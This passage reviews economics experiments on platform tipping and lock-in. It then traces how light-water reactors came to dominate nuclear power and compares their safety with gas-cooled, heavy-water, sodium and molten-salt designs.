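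Hossain, Minor and Morgan (2011) report in *Competing Matchmakers* that the market tipped to one platform when it was better for everybody. Heggedal and Helland mention an exception from the same experiments, in which the better platform was also the riskier choice and its share stayed around 50 to 60%. Two platforms coexisted reliably only when they suited different types of player and that difference outweighed any gap in quality. This agrees with Arthur's model, where strong differences in taste can keep two technologies in use.

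A later theoretical paper, *When Do Markets Tip?*, reaches similar results by assuming that people are slightly less than fully rational about what others will do. It adds a case in which users can join more than one platform. One platform may then serve everybody while the losing platform survives as a backup for some users.

Minor describes the experiments for managers in *From Netscape to eHarmony*, published in strategy+business. Players eventually all chose the superior platform, even when switching was costly and the inferior one had a head start. Minor's advice to businesses is much more cautious. Once a real market has tipped, a newcomer's offer "would have to be overwhelming", because few sellers will join an auction site that has no buyers. The players overcame the same problem on a small scale, so this advice must rest on something the experiments did not include, such as the size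 of real markets.

Brown and Morgan (2009), in *How Much Is a Dollar Worth?*, ran field experiments on eBay and Yahoo auctions and found that prices on eBay were consistently 20 to 70% higher. Prices should have been about equal if the two sites had been in a stable balance, so Brown and Morgan concluded that the market was probably tipping. Their result shows that the pull of a larger platform can be strong outside the laboratory, but the price gap cannot show which site was better designed.

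### Who moves first

In Hossain and Morgan's games, a player who tried the other platform could go back in the next period. Many real choices are harder to undo. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner modelled such a case in 1985, and Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin tested it in the laboratory in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2016).

Two players start on an old platform. Each privately receives a random number between 0 and 10 that measures how much they like a new platform. If both stay, each gets 7. If both switch, each gets their own number plus 2, so both gain when both numbers are above 5. A player who stays while the other switches gets 5. A player who switches alone gets their own number in the mild version of the game and half of it in the harsh version. Each player can switch immediately or wait to see what the other does, but can't switch back.

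In theory, a player with a number above 3 will follow a partner who switches, but will switch first only with a number above 6 in the mild version, or above 7.3 in the harsh one, where the penalty for switching alone is larger. Two players with numbers just above 5 would both like to switch, but each waits for the other. Given these thresholds, 4% of the pairs who would both gain from switching should stay put in the mild version, and 21% in the harsh one.

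The data cover 1,913 games. Followers behaved almost exactly as the theory predicts. When their partner led, players whose numbers made following worthwhile followed 90% of the time in the mild version and 87% in the harsh one. When their partner stayed, more than 90% of them stayed too. Fewer players led than predicted. Among players with numbers above 7, 92% led in the mild version, where they would gain even if nobody followed, but only 71% led in the harsh version, where they had to trust the other player to follow.

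Communication helped in a session with 20 students, where players could first send a non-binding message. Pairs who sent the same message nearly always acted on it. Subsidies looked less promising in the analysis by Heggedal and colleagues, where insuring leaders against failure or paying pairs to switch together made outcomes less efficient overall. They advise particular care with subsidies when the benefits of the new technology are uncertain.

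They also describe an experiment by Brindisi and others (2014) that used the same order of moves but made players uncertain about how good the move was, instead of about each other's tastes. In that experiment, the players' need to match each other did not strongly determine the outcome. Choosing a new technology of unknown merit is more like that experiment, so people may not follow each other as often as the high rate in the Norwegian data suggests.

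### Habit and accumulated reputation

Weghake and Grabicki (2017), in *The Qwerty Phenomenon*, argue that earlier studies rejected lock-in because they left out status quo bias, the tendency to prefer an arrangement just because it is the current one. On this view, whoever reaches customers first becomes the status quo, almost regardless of quality. They support this with examples of inferior market leaders, but expect the harm to be temporary because innovators eventually displace the leader with a new business model.

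Their complaint has some merit. Heggedal and colleagues, for instance, labelled the two platforms "circle" and "square" so that words like "incumbent" would not sway participants. Neutral labels are good practice for testing a theory of strategy, but they remove a likely cause of lock-in from the experiment.

A more recent online experiment by Ciotti, Hornuf and Stenzhorn (2023) found lock-in among workers who would lose their ratings by leaving a platform. These workers stayed, and the platform could profit from that. When workers could take their ratings with them, those with high ratings earned more. Money was the main reason for switching, although workers also reacted to fees they thought unfair. A worker's own reputation is enough to cause this kind of lock-in, even without expectations about other people.

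A pattern imposed at the start can also persist. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and others in which groups of six played ten rounds of a game about paying to prevent a shared loss. For the first three rounds, the software made three poor players pay the maximum and three rich players pay nothing. Once the players could choose, the rich still paid much less than the poor. The rich gained from this pattern, so self-interest may partly explain why it persisted.

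### How far the models' warning survives

The experiments seriously weaken the claim that expectations alone will keep people on a worse option. Small groups who knew the payoffs usually switched to the better one, even without an owner to steer them, which is more than Liebowitz and Margolis had argued. In the Norwegian replication, 60 to 65% of players typically moved to the better platform as soon as it opened.

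But the better platform in these games was better from the start, while in Arthur's example of an inefficient outcome, the better technology becomes better only with use. None of the platform experiments had payoffs like that, so no player had to accept a worse result now to develop something better for later. Hossain and Morgan's players also read the payoffs from a table, whereas the planner in Cowan's bandit model has to learn them by trial. The experiments therefore do not test the main way the models produce a bad outcome.

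Market size also matters. If everyone on the worse platform has a 10% chance of trying the other one in each period, at least one player of each type in a four-player market will move in the same period about once in 28 periods. If half the users in a market of 1,000 likewise had to move together, this would practically never happen by chance. Those users might also have spent years on training and equipment, whereas the Norwegian students spent about 75 minutes in the laboratory and earned an average of 196 kroner.

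In the platform games, only the people choosing a platform received payoffs, so the experiments did not test what happens when a design harms outsiders. If users reliably settle on the platform that benefits them most, they will do so even when it is dangerous to others.

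## How light-water reactors came to dominate nuclear power

Engineers choosing between nuclear reactor designs in the 1940s and 1950s had to guess the cost of machines that nobody had built, and each full-size plant took years to finish. Even so, within about twenty years most of the world's buyers had settled on one design, the light-water reactor.

The standard account, Robin Cowan's *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), attributes the dominance of light water largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. This gave light water a long head start when a civilian power market emerged, and it was entrenched by the time rival designs were ready. Separately, Cowan considers light water the inferior design. Historians confirm most of this sequence of events, but their evidence also suggests that American conditions favoured light water from early on,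 which would give chance a smaller role in the outcome.

### Coolants, moderators and fuel

When a uranium atom splits, it releases heat and a few neutrons, which can split further atoms and so sustain a chain reaction. The neutrons emerge too fast to do this efficiently, so most reactors contain a moderator, a material that slows them down. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Three combinations became the main rivals for generating electricity:

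| Design | Moderator | Coolant | Usual fuel at first | Early backers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | United States |
| Heavy water | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Canada |
| Gas-graphite | Graphite | Gas | Natural uranium | Britain, France |

Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen, and makes up only about one part in 5,000 of natural water. Light-water reactors use ordinary water, which is cheap but absorbs so many neutrons that they need uranium enriched in the easily split form, uranium-235. They come in two versions. The pressurised-water reactor keeps its water from boiling and passes the heat to a second circuit, while the boiling-water reactor sends its own steam to the turbine. Westinghouse became the main American supplier of the pressurised-water version and General Electric of the boiling-water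 version.

Access to enriched uranium largely explains which reactor design each country started with. DeLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, compared reactor programmes in six countries. The United States had enriched uranium from its weapons programme, but a 1946 law stopped it from sharing nuclear research with other countries, including its wartime allies. Britain and France also wanted plutonium for bombs, and gas-graphite reactors could produce it from natural uranium. Canada had worked on heavy water during the war, had plenty of natural uranium and chose not to build bombs. In the terms of Arthur's model, these countries were different types of adopter, each with good reasons for the design it preferred.

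### An open field in the 1950s

According to Cowan, about 100 types of reactor did not look obviously impractical in 1955, and engineers were still seriously considering about 12 in 1958. Estimates of their running costs conflicted. Studies by American companies between 1951 and 1953 favoured light water. Theodore Stern's 1954 summary, cited by Cowan, put the boiling-water reactor at 6.4 mills (tenths of a US cent) per kilowatt-hour. A fast breeder, which makes new fuel as it runs, came to 6.5 mills, pressurised water to 6.8, and a graphite reactor cooled by liquid sodium to 10.3. Stern warned that even the difference between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of uncertainty.

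Later estimates favoured gas-graphite. J. A. Lane reviewed data from an international conference in Geneva and from later work, and estimated costs of 4.7 mills for gas-graphite and 14.7 for light water. Cowan points out that the light-water figures assumed small plants, which disadvantaged the design if larger plants were cheaper per unit of power. Another study, Project Size-Up, put gas-graphite at 8.0 mills and light water at 13.1 in Britain, but at 17.9 and 19.6 in the United States. The country therefore affected the estimated cost more than the design did. On these figures, a British utility had a strong reason to prefer gas-graphite, but an American one could expect to save only about 9% by choosing it.

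The estimates for light water alone ranged from 6.4 to 19.6 mills, a threefold difference, about as large as the gap Lane found between the two designs. Experts disagreed too. In June 1957 the trade journal *Nucleonics* published a debate on whether reactors should use natural or enriched uranium, with two speakers on each side. A vice president of Atomic Energy of Canada argued for natural uranium and a speaker from Westinghouse argued for enriched uranium, each defending the kind of reactor his employer was developing.

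### A reactor for submarines

By then the US Navy had already chosen a water-cooled reactor. A nuclear submarine needs no air for its engine and can stay submerged for weeks, so the Navy was willing to pay for a reactor that no power company would have bought. According to the U.S. Naval Institute (1970), an early report on a nuclear submarine had proposed cooling the reactor with a liquid mixture of sodium and potassium, but the Navy shelved it.

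*Nuclear Navy* (Hewlett and Duncan, 1974), a history sponsored by the US Atomic Energy Commission, is the fullest account of what followed. Hyman Rickover, the officer who built the nuclear navy, suggested the book and opened his files for it, but agreed to review the text only for secrecy and factual accuracy. Hewlett and Duncan trace the water-cooled design to Alvin Weinberg, a physicist at the government laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, who suggested in 1946 using pressurised water as both moderator and coolant. In the autumn of 1947 Rickover persuaded engineers at Oak Ridge to turn from a troubled gas-cooled project to Weinberg's idea, and by December they had a preliminary design. Rickover also committed to zirconium as a core material, although it was available only in laboratory quantities and at enormous prices.

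Cowan notes that other studies were unfinished when Rickover made his decision. Hewlett and Duncan's account supports this but also shows that the Navy hedged. Walter Zinn, who directed the Argonne laboratory near Chicago, wanted to study water, gas and liquid metal side by side and start engineering only once the most promising one was clear. The Navy feared these studies would never end, so it demanded that industrial companies begin building and work on more than one design in case one failed. By October 1948, the plan was for Westinghouse to develop pressurised water, General Electric liquid sodium, and a third company gas.

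Water also had a practical advantage because uranium-235 was very scarce. One or two of the sodium-cooled reactors that General Electric proposed would have needed enough of it to power as many as six slow-neutron reactors, such as the water-cooled design. Rickover therefore wanted a slow-neutron reactor first, even if that meant losing General Electric. Zinn's laboratory had not finished its own comparison, but it too seemed likely to recommend pressurised water. The Navy dropped gas cooling in 1949, according to the Naval Submarine League, and continued with water and sodium.

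The water-cooled *Nautilus* began its sea trials in January 1955. The sodium-cooled *Seawolf* followed and proved less reliable, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and the Navy eventually replaced its reactor with a water-cooled one. Cowan counts 13 nuclear ships launched by the end of 1960 and another 33 under construction. The failure of the *Seawolf* helps explain why the Navy stayed with water, but not why the first American civilian plant used it, because the government made that choice while the *Seawolf* was still under construction.

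### From aircraft carrier to power station

Light-water reactors entered civilian power as a result of a budget cut. In April 1953 the Eisenhower administration cancelled a large reactor that Rickover was developing for an aircraft carrier. Thomas Murray, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, proposed saving the project by converting it into a civilian power station. The administration had also cancelled the Commission's only other experimental power project, a sodium-cooled graphite reactor, so the carrier design had no competitor at a similar stage.

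Lawrence Hafstad, the Commission's director of reactor development, objected. He agreed that Rickover would produce a working reactor soonest, but feared it might not be a good example of what nuclear power could achieve economically. Stuart McLain, who worked for Hafstad, suggested first spending a few months comparing the possibilities. Argonne was already spending nearly $2 million a year on designs that used light and heavy water. McLain also wanted to involve the national laboratories and more companies, which Rickover's tightly run organisation would have excluded.

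The commissioners met without their staff on 16 June 1953 and chose Rickover and the carrier design. No record of their discussion exists. On 9 July, while reviewing the decision, they received a letter from the congressional committee on atomic energy. The committee warned against too much emphasis on the Navy and asked to see the plans before they took effect. Murray suspected that the power industry was behind the letter and asked whether the Commission or the committee was running the programme. The Commission then reaffirmed its choice. In August the heads of the national laboratories made clear they thought the decision unwise, because it put nearly all the money for power reactors into a design that offered no impressive advances. Hewlett and Duncan conclude that the decision committed the country, at least for the moment, to "virtually exclusive development of light-water reactor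 systems".

The Cold War affected the pace of the project more than the choice of design. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device on 12 August 1953, almost two months after the June meeting. Murray wanted to respond by announcing a peaceful power station, and did so in October. The plant, at Shippingport in Pennsylvania, had to be running by the end of 1957. In 1955 the Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, saw it as the only hope of beating Britain to the world's first full-scale nuclear power station. Britain was first, in October 1956, when its gas-graphite reactors at Calder Hall began supplying the national grid.

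The deadline also left little time to compare alternatives within the project. Rickover's engineers had to decide whether most of the fuel should be a uranium alloy or uranium dioxide, a ceramic. Rickover preferred the alloy, but at a meeting in April 1955 he listened to both sides, telephoned a British metallurgist about one technical point and chose the oxide before all the evidence was in. Uranium dioxide later became the standard fuel for light-water reactors.

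Shippingport also gave manufacturers experience with light-water reactors. Westinghouse designed the reactor, Combustion Engineering made its pressure vessel, and Babcock & Wilcox was among the makers of its steam generators. The latter two firms later sold complete light-water plants. The local power company, Duquesne Light, offered to contribute over $30 million in land, equipment and payments for steam over five years, compared with $24 million in the next best of nine proposals. Its liability was limited, and its chairman was betting that the government would later cover any excess operating costs, so the company could make a generous offer without having to believe that light water was the cheapest design.

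### Subsidies, fixed prices and a wave of orders

Western Europe was the next large market. In the late 1950s six countries set up Euratom, a joint organisation for developing nuclear energy. France, the only member with its own reactor technology, hoped that Euratom would spread gas-graphite across the continent. But the United States offered Euratom subsidies that, according to Cowan, applied only to reactor types already tested in America. In practice this restriction helped Westinghouse, General Electric and their European subsidiaries. By the end of 1960 the two companies had finished or begun eight power reactors in Europe and the United States.

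American utilities were still reluctant to buy without government help. General Electric and Westinghouse won them over with turnkey contracts, in which the supplier agrees a price before construction and bears any unforeseen costs. General Electric's Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, announced in 1963, was expected to produce electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60% below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had given a year earlier. Its planned output was 515 megawatts (MW), nearly three times that of Dresden, the 180 MW plant General Electric had completed in 1960.

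The low prices reflected what the suppliers hoped to achieve, but were far too low. Cowan counts thirteen turnkey plants. DeLeon counts twelve and cites an estimate that the two companies lost over $750 million on them, or more than $60 million per plant. Cowan compares the contracts to the Euratom subsidies because both lowered the buyer's cost of going first. The companies spent money to win early adopters, as Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a promising technology to do. No supplier of a rival design made a comparable offer in the American market.

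Orders then rose quickly. By deLeon's count, American utilities ordered six light-water reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 30 in 1967. These reactors were much larger than those already operating. In 1968 the average size ordered was 926 MW, while the largest light-water reactor with at least a year's service produced 200 MW. Cowan takes these figures from *Light Water*, a 1978 book by Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian, who emphasised that buyers relied on suppliers' claims about the next, larger generation of plants. Most of these claims turned out to be far from true. However, *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*, an Atomic Insights blog series based on the same book, argues that much of the forecasters' optimism was technically justified.

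In Cowan's interpretation, Europe's willingness to abandon its own gas-graphite technology encouraged American utilities to trust light-water reactors, and the rush of American orders encouraged Europeans to keep buying them. This is an inference about motives, but the French debate described below gives it some support.

*Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* reports successful American demonstrations of rival reactors cooled by liquid metal and by helium. Yet light water was the norm among the 22 reactors operating in the United States in 1970 and the more than 50 under construction. Besides proof that a design worked, which a demonstration could provide, utilities wanted a fixed price, a supplier with other customers and some assurance that the design had a future. Despite the many orders for light-water reactors, RAND's *Development and Commercialization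 of the Light Water Reactor, 1946-1976* still called their commercial success uncertain.

### Countries that began with other designs

Britain's gas-graphite reactors did not become dominant, despite an early lead in civilian plants. Britain had the first large nuclear power station and, in 1959, export orders from Japan and Italy. DeLeon concludes that starting early gave no clear advantage and may have tied British industry to an outdated technology. In the mid-1960s the government chose an improved British design, the advanced gas-cooled reactor, over an American boiling-water reactor. After long delays in building it, the national electricity board asked for American pressurised-water reactors in 1973. The government instead chose a British design that used heavy water and steam. That design also ran into difficulties, and the board was still asking for the American reactor in 1978.

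France's atomic energy agency wanted to keep building gas-graphite reactors, but the state electricity company increasingly opposed this. The company had agreed in 1960 to build a pressurised-water reactor with Belgium, so it had some experience of both designs. By 1967 it was campaigning openly for a change, citing the recent fall in American costs. French manufacturers feared that a design nobody else used would shut them out of export markets. Both the company and the manufacturers pointed to West Germany, which had chosen American technology. President de Gaulle's government decided to continue with gas-graphite, but in late 1969 his successor, Georges Pompidou, announced a switch to light water. France ordered its first 900 MW pressurised-water reactor in 1970 and three more in 1971.

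Part of the French case for switching therefore rested on other buyers' choices and on American prices that the suppliers had set too low. This is good evidence of increasing returns, but it does not prove that the switch was a mistake, because a manufacturer that expects to export has a sound reason to build what foreign buyers want.

Canada kept its own heavy-water design. Its first demonstration reactor began supplying electricity in 1962, and two years later the utility Ontario Hydro ordered two 500 MW plants, paying 40% of the cost while the federal and provincial governments paid the rest. By December 1973 Canada was generating 85% more nuclear electricity per person than the United States. The developer, the utility and the manufacturer had worked together from the start, which deLeon thinks mattered more than being early. Heavy-water reactors remained marginal elsewhere. Cowan lists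 small reactors in Sweden, France and Britain, none larger than 92 MW.

The Soviet Union comes closest to a rerun of the American decision. Its scientists developed at least six types of reactor, demonstrated four and settled on two: the pressurised-water reactor and a graphite reactor cooled by ordinary water. They did so without American salesmen or subsidies. But the Soviet Union also had nuclear submarines and enriched uranium from a weapons programme, so its choice may reflect the same military influences that Cowan describes in the United States. Even so, the Soviet choice suggests that light water's success did not depend on Rickover alone.

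### How much builders learned

Cowan's explanation depends on reactor designs becoming more attractive as they were used, and several studies of the period measured this effect. Martin Zimmerman estimated in 1982 that completing a first plant cut the cost of future plants by 12%, and completing a second cut it by a further 4%. Cowan also cites W. E. Mooz's work on construction costs and a study by Paul Joskow and George Rozanski of how operating reliability improved with experience. Operators at Pickering, a heavy-water station in Ontario, learned to start up successive reactors more quickly, which shows that learning was not limited to light-water reactors.

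Zimmerman's two steps together reduce costs by about 15%. Applying that reduction to Project Size-Up's American estimates would lower the cost of light water from 19.6 to about 16.6 mills, below the 17.9 mills for an untried gas-graphite plant. In Britain, the cost would fall from 13.1 to about 11.1 mills, still well above the 8.0 for gas-graphite. A head start of two plants could therefore have made light water the cheaper design in the United States but not in Britain. This calculation combines two uncertain sources, so it gives only a rough idea of the size of the effect.

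Zimmerman's figures also show that most of the gain from experience came with the first plant. A rival could have matched that gain by building one or two plants, if somebody had paid for them. In Arthur's model, returns that level off so early are too weak to keep a large market locked in by themselves. Light water's lead probably owed more to years of naval development, experienced suppliers and the expectations of buyers, who were ordering plants well before anyone had learned from the previous ones.

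### When the choice was open

The choice of reactor was easiest to influence between 1946 and 1953. In 1947 and 1948 a handful of naval officers, laboratory directors and commissioners could have changed the Navy's main design, but they were choosing a submarine engine and had little reason to think about power stations. By June 1953 the commissioners knew they were choosing a civilian reactor, and their own staff had told them that the comparison was incomplete. Waiting would have taken a few months and cost perhaps a few million dollars, while Rickover estimated that the plant would cost up to $55 million to build.

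Hafstad's plan would have kept the choice open, but the delay might not have changed the result. Argonne's studies included light water, and industry estimates at the time ranked it near the top. Allen (1976), in *Lessons from Early Experience in Reactor Development*, similarly advised governments to keep research separate from demonstration and not to concentrate all development on one project. DeLeon (1976), in *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies*, found that the most successful countries had typically developed several types of reactor, although Canada did well with one.

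There was another opportunity to influence the choice of reactor in the late 1950s. Lane's estimates were public by 1957, no reactor had a large share of the civilian market, and governments were still paying for most of the plants. A subsidy open to any promising reactor, instead of only those tested in America, would have given gas-graphite a fairer chance in Europe. After 1963 the outcome became much harder to influence. A rival supplier would have had to match losses of several hundred million dollars, and after the orders of 1966 and 1967 it would also have had to persuade utilities to leave a design that most of their peers had just chosen. By 1969 even France, which had a working alternative and a government that had defended it, was ready to give that alternative up.

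The documents establish the order of these events, the warnings that officials received and the losses that suppliers accepted, but Cowan's claim that a different choice by the Navy would have produced a different civilian winner is an inference. It is plausible because the Navy paid for the early development and trained the firms that later sold the plants. But the United States also had enriched uranium, which would have made light water attractive to American builders whatever the Navy chose. Separating the two influences would require a country that had plentiful enriched uranium of its own and no interest in nuclear submarines, and no such country existed in the early 1950s.

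## Whether a safer reactor design lost

The success of light-water reactors is a warning about safety only if they displaced a safer design. Some writers assume they did. Park (2012) argues in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents. The Understanding Society blog post *Technology lock-in accidents* identifies the molten-salt reactor as the better design that lost. In this reactor, which Oak Ridge first developed in the 1950s, the fuel circulates dissolved in a hot liquid salt.

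The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious. In *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), it said the public might never accept even much-improved light-water reactors as safe. It recommended research on alternatives and identified three promising ones: gas-cooled reactors, heavy-water reactors and a Swedish concept called PIUS. But PIUS is itself a light-water reactor, so a safer reactor did not necessarily require a different coolant. Its core sits in a pool of water containing boron. If the pumps fail, this water floods the core and the boron stops the chain reaction.

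### Why some cores are hard to melt

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive. This decay heat is about 6% of full power at first and about 0.5% a day later, which is 15 megawatts (MW) in a reactor that normally produces 3,000 MW of heat. The fuel in a light-water reactor must therefore stay covered with water long after shutdown. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami cut the power to the cooling systems, and three cores melted.

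High-temperature gas-cooled reactors avoid this problem in several ways. Their coolant, helium, cannot boil away, and their graphite moderator absorbs a great deal of heat. In the pebble-bed version, the fuel is in balls 6 centimetres across. According to *The pebble bed reactor at the Shidaowan nuclear power plant*, an article by the German nuclear safety organisation GRS, each ball contains 10,000 to 20,000 particles about a millimetre wide, with layers of carbon and silicon carbide around a uranium core. These layers hold in radioactive material at temperatures up to about 1,600°C.

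The most important difference is power density. According to Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, China's HTR-PM, the only gas-cooled pebble-bed reactor in commercial operation, produces about 3.2 MW of heat per cubic metre of core, roughly a thirtieth as much as a pressurised-water reactor. At that density, decay heat can escape through the reactor's walls without pumps.

This protection makes the reactor very bulky. A core producing 3,000 MW of heat would fill more than 900 cubic metres, compared with about 30 in a pressurised-water reactor. Engineers also have to limit the power and diameter of each unit, because heat from the middle of a very large core would have too far to travel. The HTR-PM's two reactors together generate about 211 MW of electricity, so matching one large modern plant would take nine or ten such reactors. Much of the safety advantage comes from small size, and utilities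 were moving towards larger reactors in the 1960s.

The Canadian heavy-water reactor, Candu, holds its fuel in several hundred narrow pressure tubes instead of one large vessel, and a burst tube is a much smaller accident than a burst vessel. The tubes run through a tank of cool heavy water, which can absorb heat if the normal coolant is lost.

### What can go wrong in the rivals

In a light-water reactor, the chain reaction dies down if the coolant boils away, because the same water serves as the moderator. Designs with a separate moderator can lose this protection. In a Candu, the moderator stays in place when the coolant boils, and power tends to rise, so Candus have two independent fast shutdown systems. The Chernobyl reactor, which had a graphite moderator and water coolant, had a similar flaw, which was a major reason it exploded in 1986.

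Fast reactors cooled by liquid sodium have the same weakness. In *"Advanced" Isn't Always Better*, a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, Lyman (2021) states that designers cannot fully eliminate this weakness at commercial scale. Sodium also burns on contact with air or water.

In helium-cooled reactors, the chain reaction weakens as the temperature rises, which limits overheating. The danger is that air or water gets in and corrodes the graphite. GRS considers serious air entry unlikely because it would take two leaks at once. Water is harder to rule out because the steam generator runs at a higher pressure than the reactor, so a leak would push steam towards the core. The steam would speed up the chain reaction as well as corrode the graphite. To reduce this risk, the HTR-PM's designers placed the steam generator lower than the core and made it possible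 to isolate the generator.

The HTR-PM lacks the pressure-tight containment building that surrounds a typical light-water reactor, and relies mainly on the fuel coatings to hold in radioactive material. Its safety therefore depends on manufacturing enormous numbers of fuel particles to a very high standard. Lyman reports that operators in Idaho had to end one test of such fuel early because the fuel was releasing too much radioactive material.

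The fuel in a molten-salt reactor cannot melt down because it is already liquid, but it is highly corrosive and continually gives off radioactive gases. Some of these quickly decay into caesium-137, the isotope that contaminated land around Chernobyl and Fukushima. Lyman also warns that an interruption in cooling could destroy such a reactor within minutes. Understanding Society calls the engineering challenges "readily solved", but nobody has yet solved them in a commercial plant.

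Fuel has melted in light-water reactors, but also in the sodium-cooled Fermi 1 reactor in Michigan, in 1966, and in two French gas-graphite reactors at Saint-Laurent, in 1969 and 1980. Such accidents are too few, and the plants differ too much in size and age, to give a reliable accident rate for each design.

### What happened when countries built them

Britain built 14 advanced gas-cooled reactors, which use carbon dioxide as coolant and graphite as moderator. Dungeness B, the first one ordered, took from 1965 to 1983 to supply any electricity. Eight remain in service. Their graphite bricks lose weight and crack with age and cannot be replaced, which limits how long the reactors can run. The British experience counts against gas cooling on cost and reliability, although none of the 14 has had a major release of radioactivity.

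The helium-cooled plants of the same era ran poorly. The 330 MW Fort St. Vrain plant in Colorado delivered only about 15% of its maximum output over its life. Water from the bearings of its gas circulators repeatedly leaked into the reactor, and its owner closed it in 1989. In Germany, engineers gained much of their knowledge of pebble beds from the small AVR reactor, which operated from 1966 to 1988. Its commercial successor, the 300 MW THTR-300, started up in 1985 and shut down in September 1989 after the equivalent of only 423 days at full power. GRS gives technical, safety and economic reasons for the closure.

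Fort St. Vrain and THTR-300 were the first plants of their kind at that size, and early light-water reactors were unreliable too. According to Lyman, operators and researchers took three decades to raise the American fleet's load factor (its output as a share of the maximum) from 50% to 90%. Neither Fort St. Vrain nor THTR-300 had a successor in which its builders could correct the faults.

Candu shows that a rival could work well when a country kept building it. In the 1980s Ontario's stations regularly ranked near the top of international tables of load factors. But the design did not guarantee good performance. In 1997 the utility laid up seven of its older units after a review severely criticised its management. In 2024 the ten reactors with the highest load factors in the World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* included eight light-water reactors and one heavy-water reactor, in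 India. Heavy-water reactors make up about a tenth of the world's fleet, so this single year suggests no particular advantage or disadvantage.

The best evidence for the safety of gas cooling comes from tests on the two reactors of the HTR-PM in August and September 2023. While each reactor was producing 200 MW of heat, 80% of the 250 MW that GRS gives as full power, engineers cut the power to the helium blowers and feedwater pumps and isolated the steam generators. The shutdown rods went in, and the cores then cooled without any emergency system. The engineers kept the helium pressure under control to protect the equipment, so the tests did not show what would happen after a pipe break, though GRS says simple calculations indicate that passive cooling would suffice then too.

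In a different kind of test in March 2024, Japan's atomic energy agency, the JAEA, stopped all the gas circulators in a small test reactor running at its full 30 MW. Power fell to about zero without the shutdown system being used. Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that small helium-cooled reactors can survive a loss of cooling that would endanger an ordinary large light-water reactor. However, GRS objects to the label "inherently safe" because a reactor that cannot melt may still release radioactivity in other ways.

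### A sceptical assessment and its limits

Lyman compared the main alternatives with light-water reactors on safety, waste, uranium use, and the risk of material being diverted for weapons. Lyman judged sodium-cooled and molten-salt reactors to be less safe, and found too little information to judge the safety of helium-cooled reactors. Helium-cooled reactors would produce a larger volume of highly radioactive waste. They use uranium enriched to between 10 and 20%, compared with less than 5% in today's light-water reactors, which makes the fuel somewhat more useful for building a bomb. Lyman concluded that almost none of the alternatives offered enough improvement to justify the investment, and that light-water reactors could adopt most of their best features, including passive cooling.

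The HTR-PM results have since answered Lyman's doubt about whether passive cooling would work at commercial scale, but not his doubts about fuel quality, water leaks and containment.

Lyman had to rely mainly on qualitative judgement, because safety studies of the alternatives were less rigorous than those of light-water reactors and drew on much less operating data. Evidence of safety comes partly from use. When utilities run a design for decades, its faults become known and engineers fix many of them. A careful regulator demands extra margins for an unfamiliar design because its faults are still uncertain. As in Cowan's bandit model, the neglected option stays uncertain. Lyman's caution is still sensible for anyone licensing a reactor today, but it doesn't establish how safe the rivals would have become with the same amount of development.

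### Did experience make light water cheaper?

Later evidence challenges the early studies of learning on which Cowan's account relies. Arnulf Grubler's 2010 study, *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up*, examined a programme with the advantages of central decisions, standard designs, stable regulation and one main customer. Real construction costs per kilowatt still rose substantially as France built more reactors, a pattern Grubler called "negative learning by doing".

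Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque revisited the French case in 2015, using audited figures that had become public in 2012. They concluded that earlier work had overstated the rise in costs. Moving to larger reactors had raised costs, but costs fell as France built more reactors of the same size and type. In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus collected costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. They found that costs rose rapidly in the United States and more mildly in many other countries, with some declines, and concluded that nuclear technology has no built-in tendency to become more expensive.

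The American record is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that reactors become less expensive as builders gain experience. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues reported in 2020 that later American plants of a given design had cost more than the first. More than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect expenses such as supervising labour. The Office of Technology Assessment had already blamed part of the trouble on the rush to order large reactors before any was complete.

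Costs also varied widely between plants that used the same basic technology. The National Research Council's *Nuclear Power* (1992) gives 1988 generating costs for American nuclear plants owned by major private utilities, which ranged from 1.6 to 11.3 cents per kilowatt-hour. Nearly all of the difference was due to the cost of capital. Some of the cheap plants were probably older and largely paid off, but the date and management of a project evidently still mattered a great deal. The comparisons of the 1950s ranked designs by much smaller differences, so they could not have predicted which would be cheapest.

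Rising construction costs do not rule out increasing returns, because operators also learned from running plants. Raising a plant's load factor from 50% to 90% cuts its fixed costs per unit of electricity by 44%. Buyers also gained from suppliers, trained staff and evidence of reliability. But these benefits differ from the falling construction costs in Cowan's account, and some, such as better management, could have carried over to another design.

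### What has kept light water in place

The simplest explanation is that light-water reactors are good enough. According to a column in Nuclear Engineering International, utilities value a design with a fifty-year record and established suppliers, skilled workers and regulators. Few want to be the first to build something new, especially since recent cost overruns on light-water plants give no reason to expect an unfamiliar design to be easier. The column's example is Nuward, a small French pressurised-water reactor project whose developers went back to proven components after talking to utilities.

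This explanation is hard to separate from lock-in, because the track record and suppliers also result from earlier adoption. Countries new to nuclear power offer a partial test. Turkey, Egypt and Bangladesh had no commercial reactors to replace or nuclear workforce to retrain, and all three are building pressurised-water reactors. Switching costs at home cannot explain their choice, though all three benefit from experience abroad, and Egypt and Turkey also from Russian finance. China is a stronger test because it has built several designs itself. In October 2025 it was building 31 pressurised-water reactors and only two of any other type.

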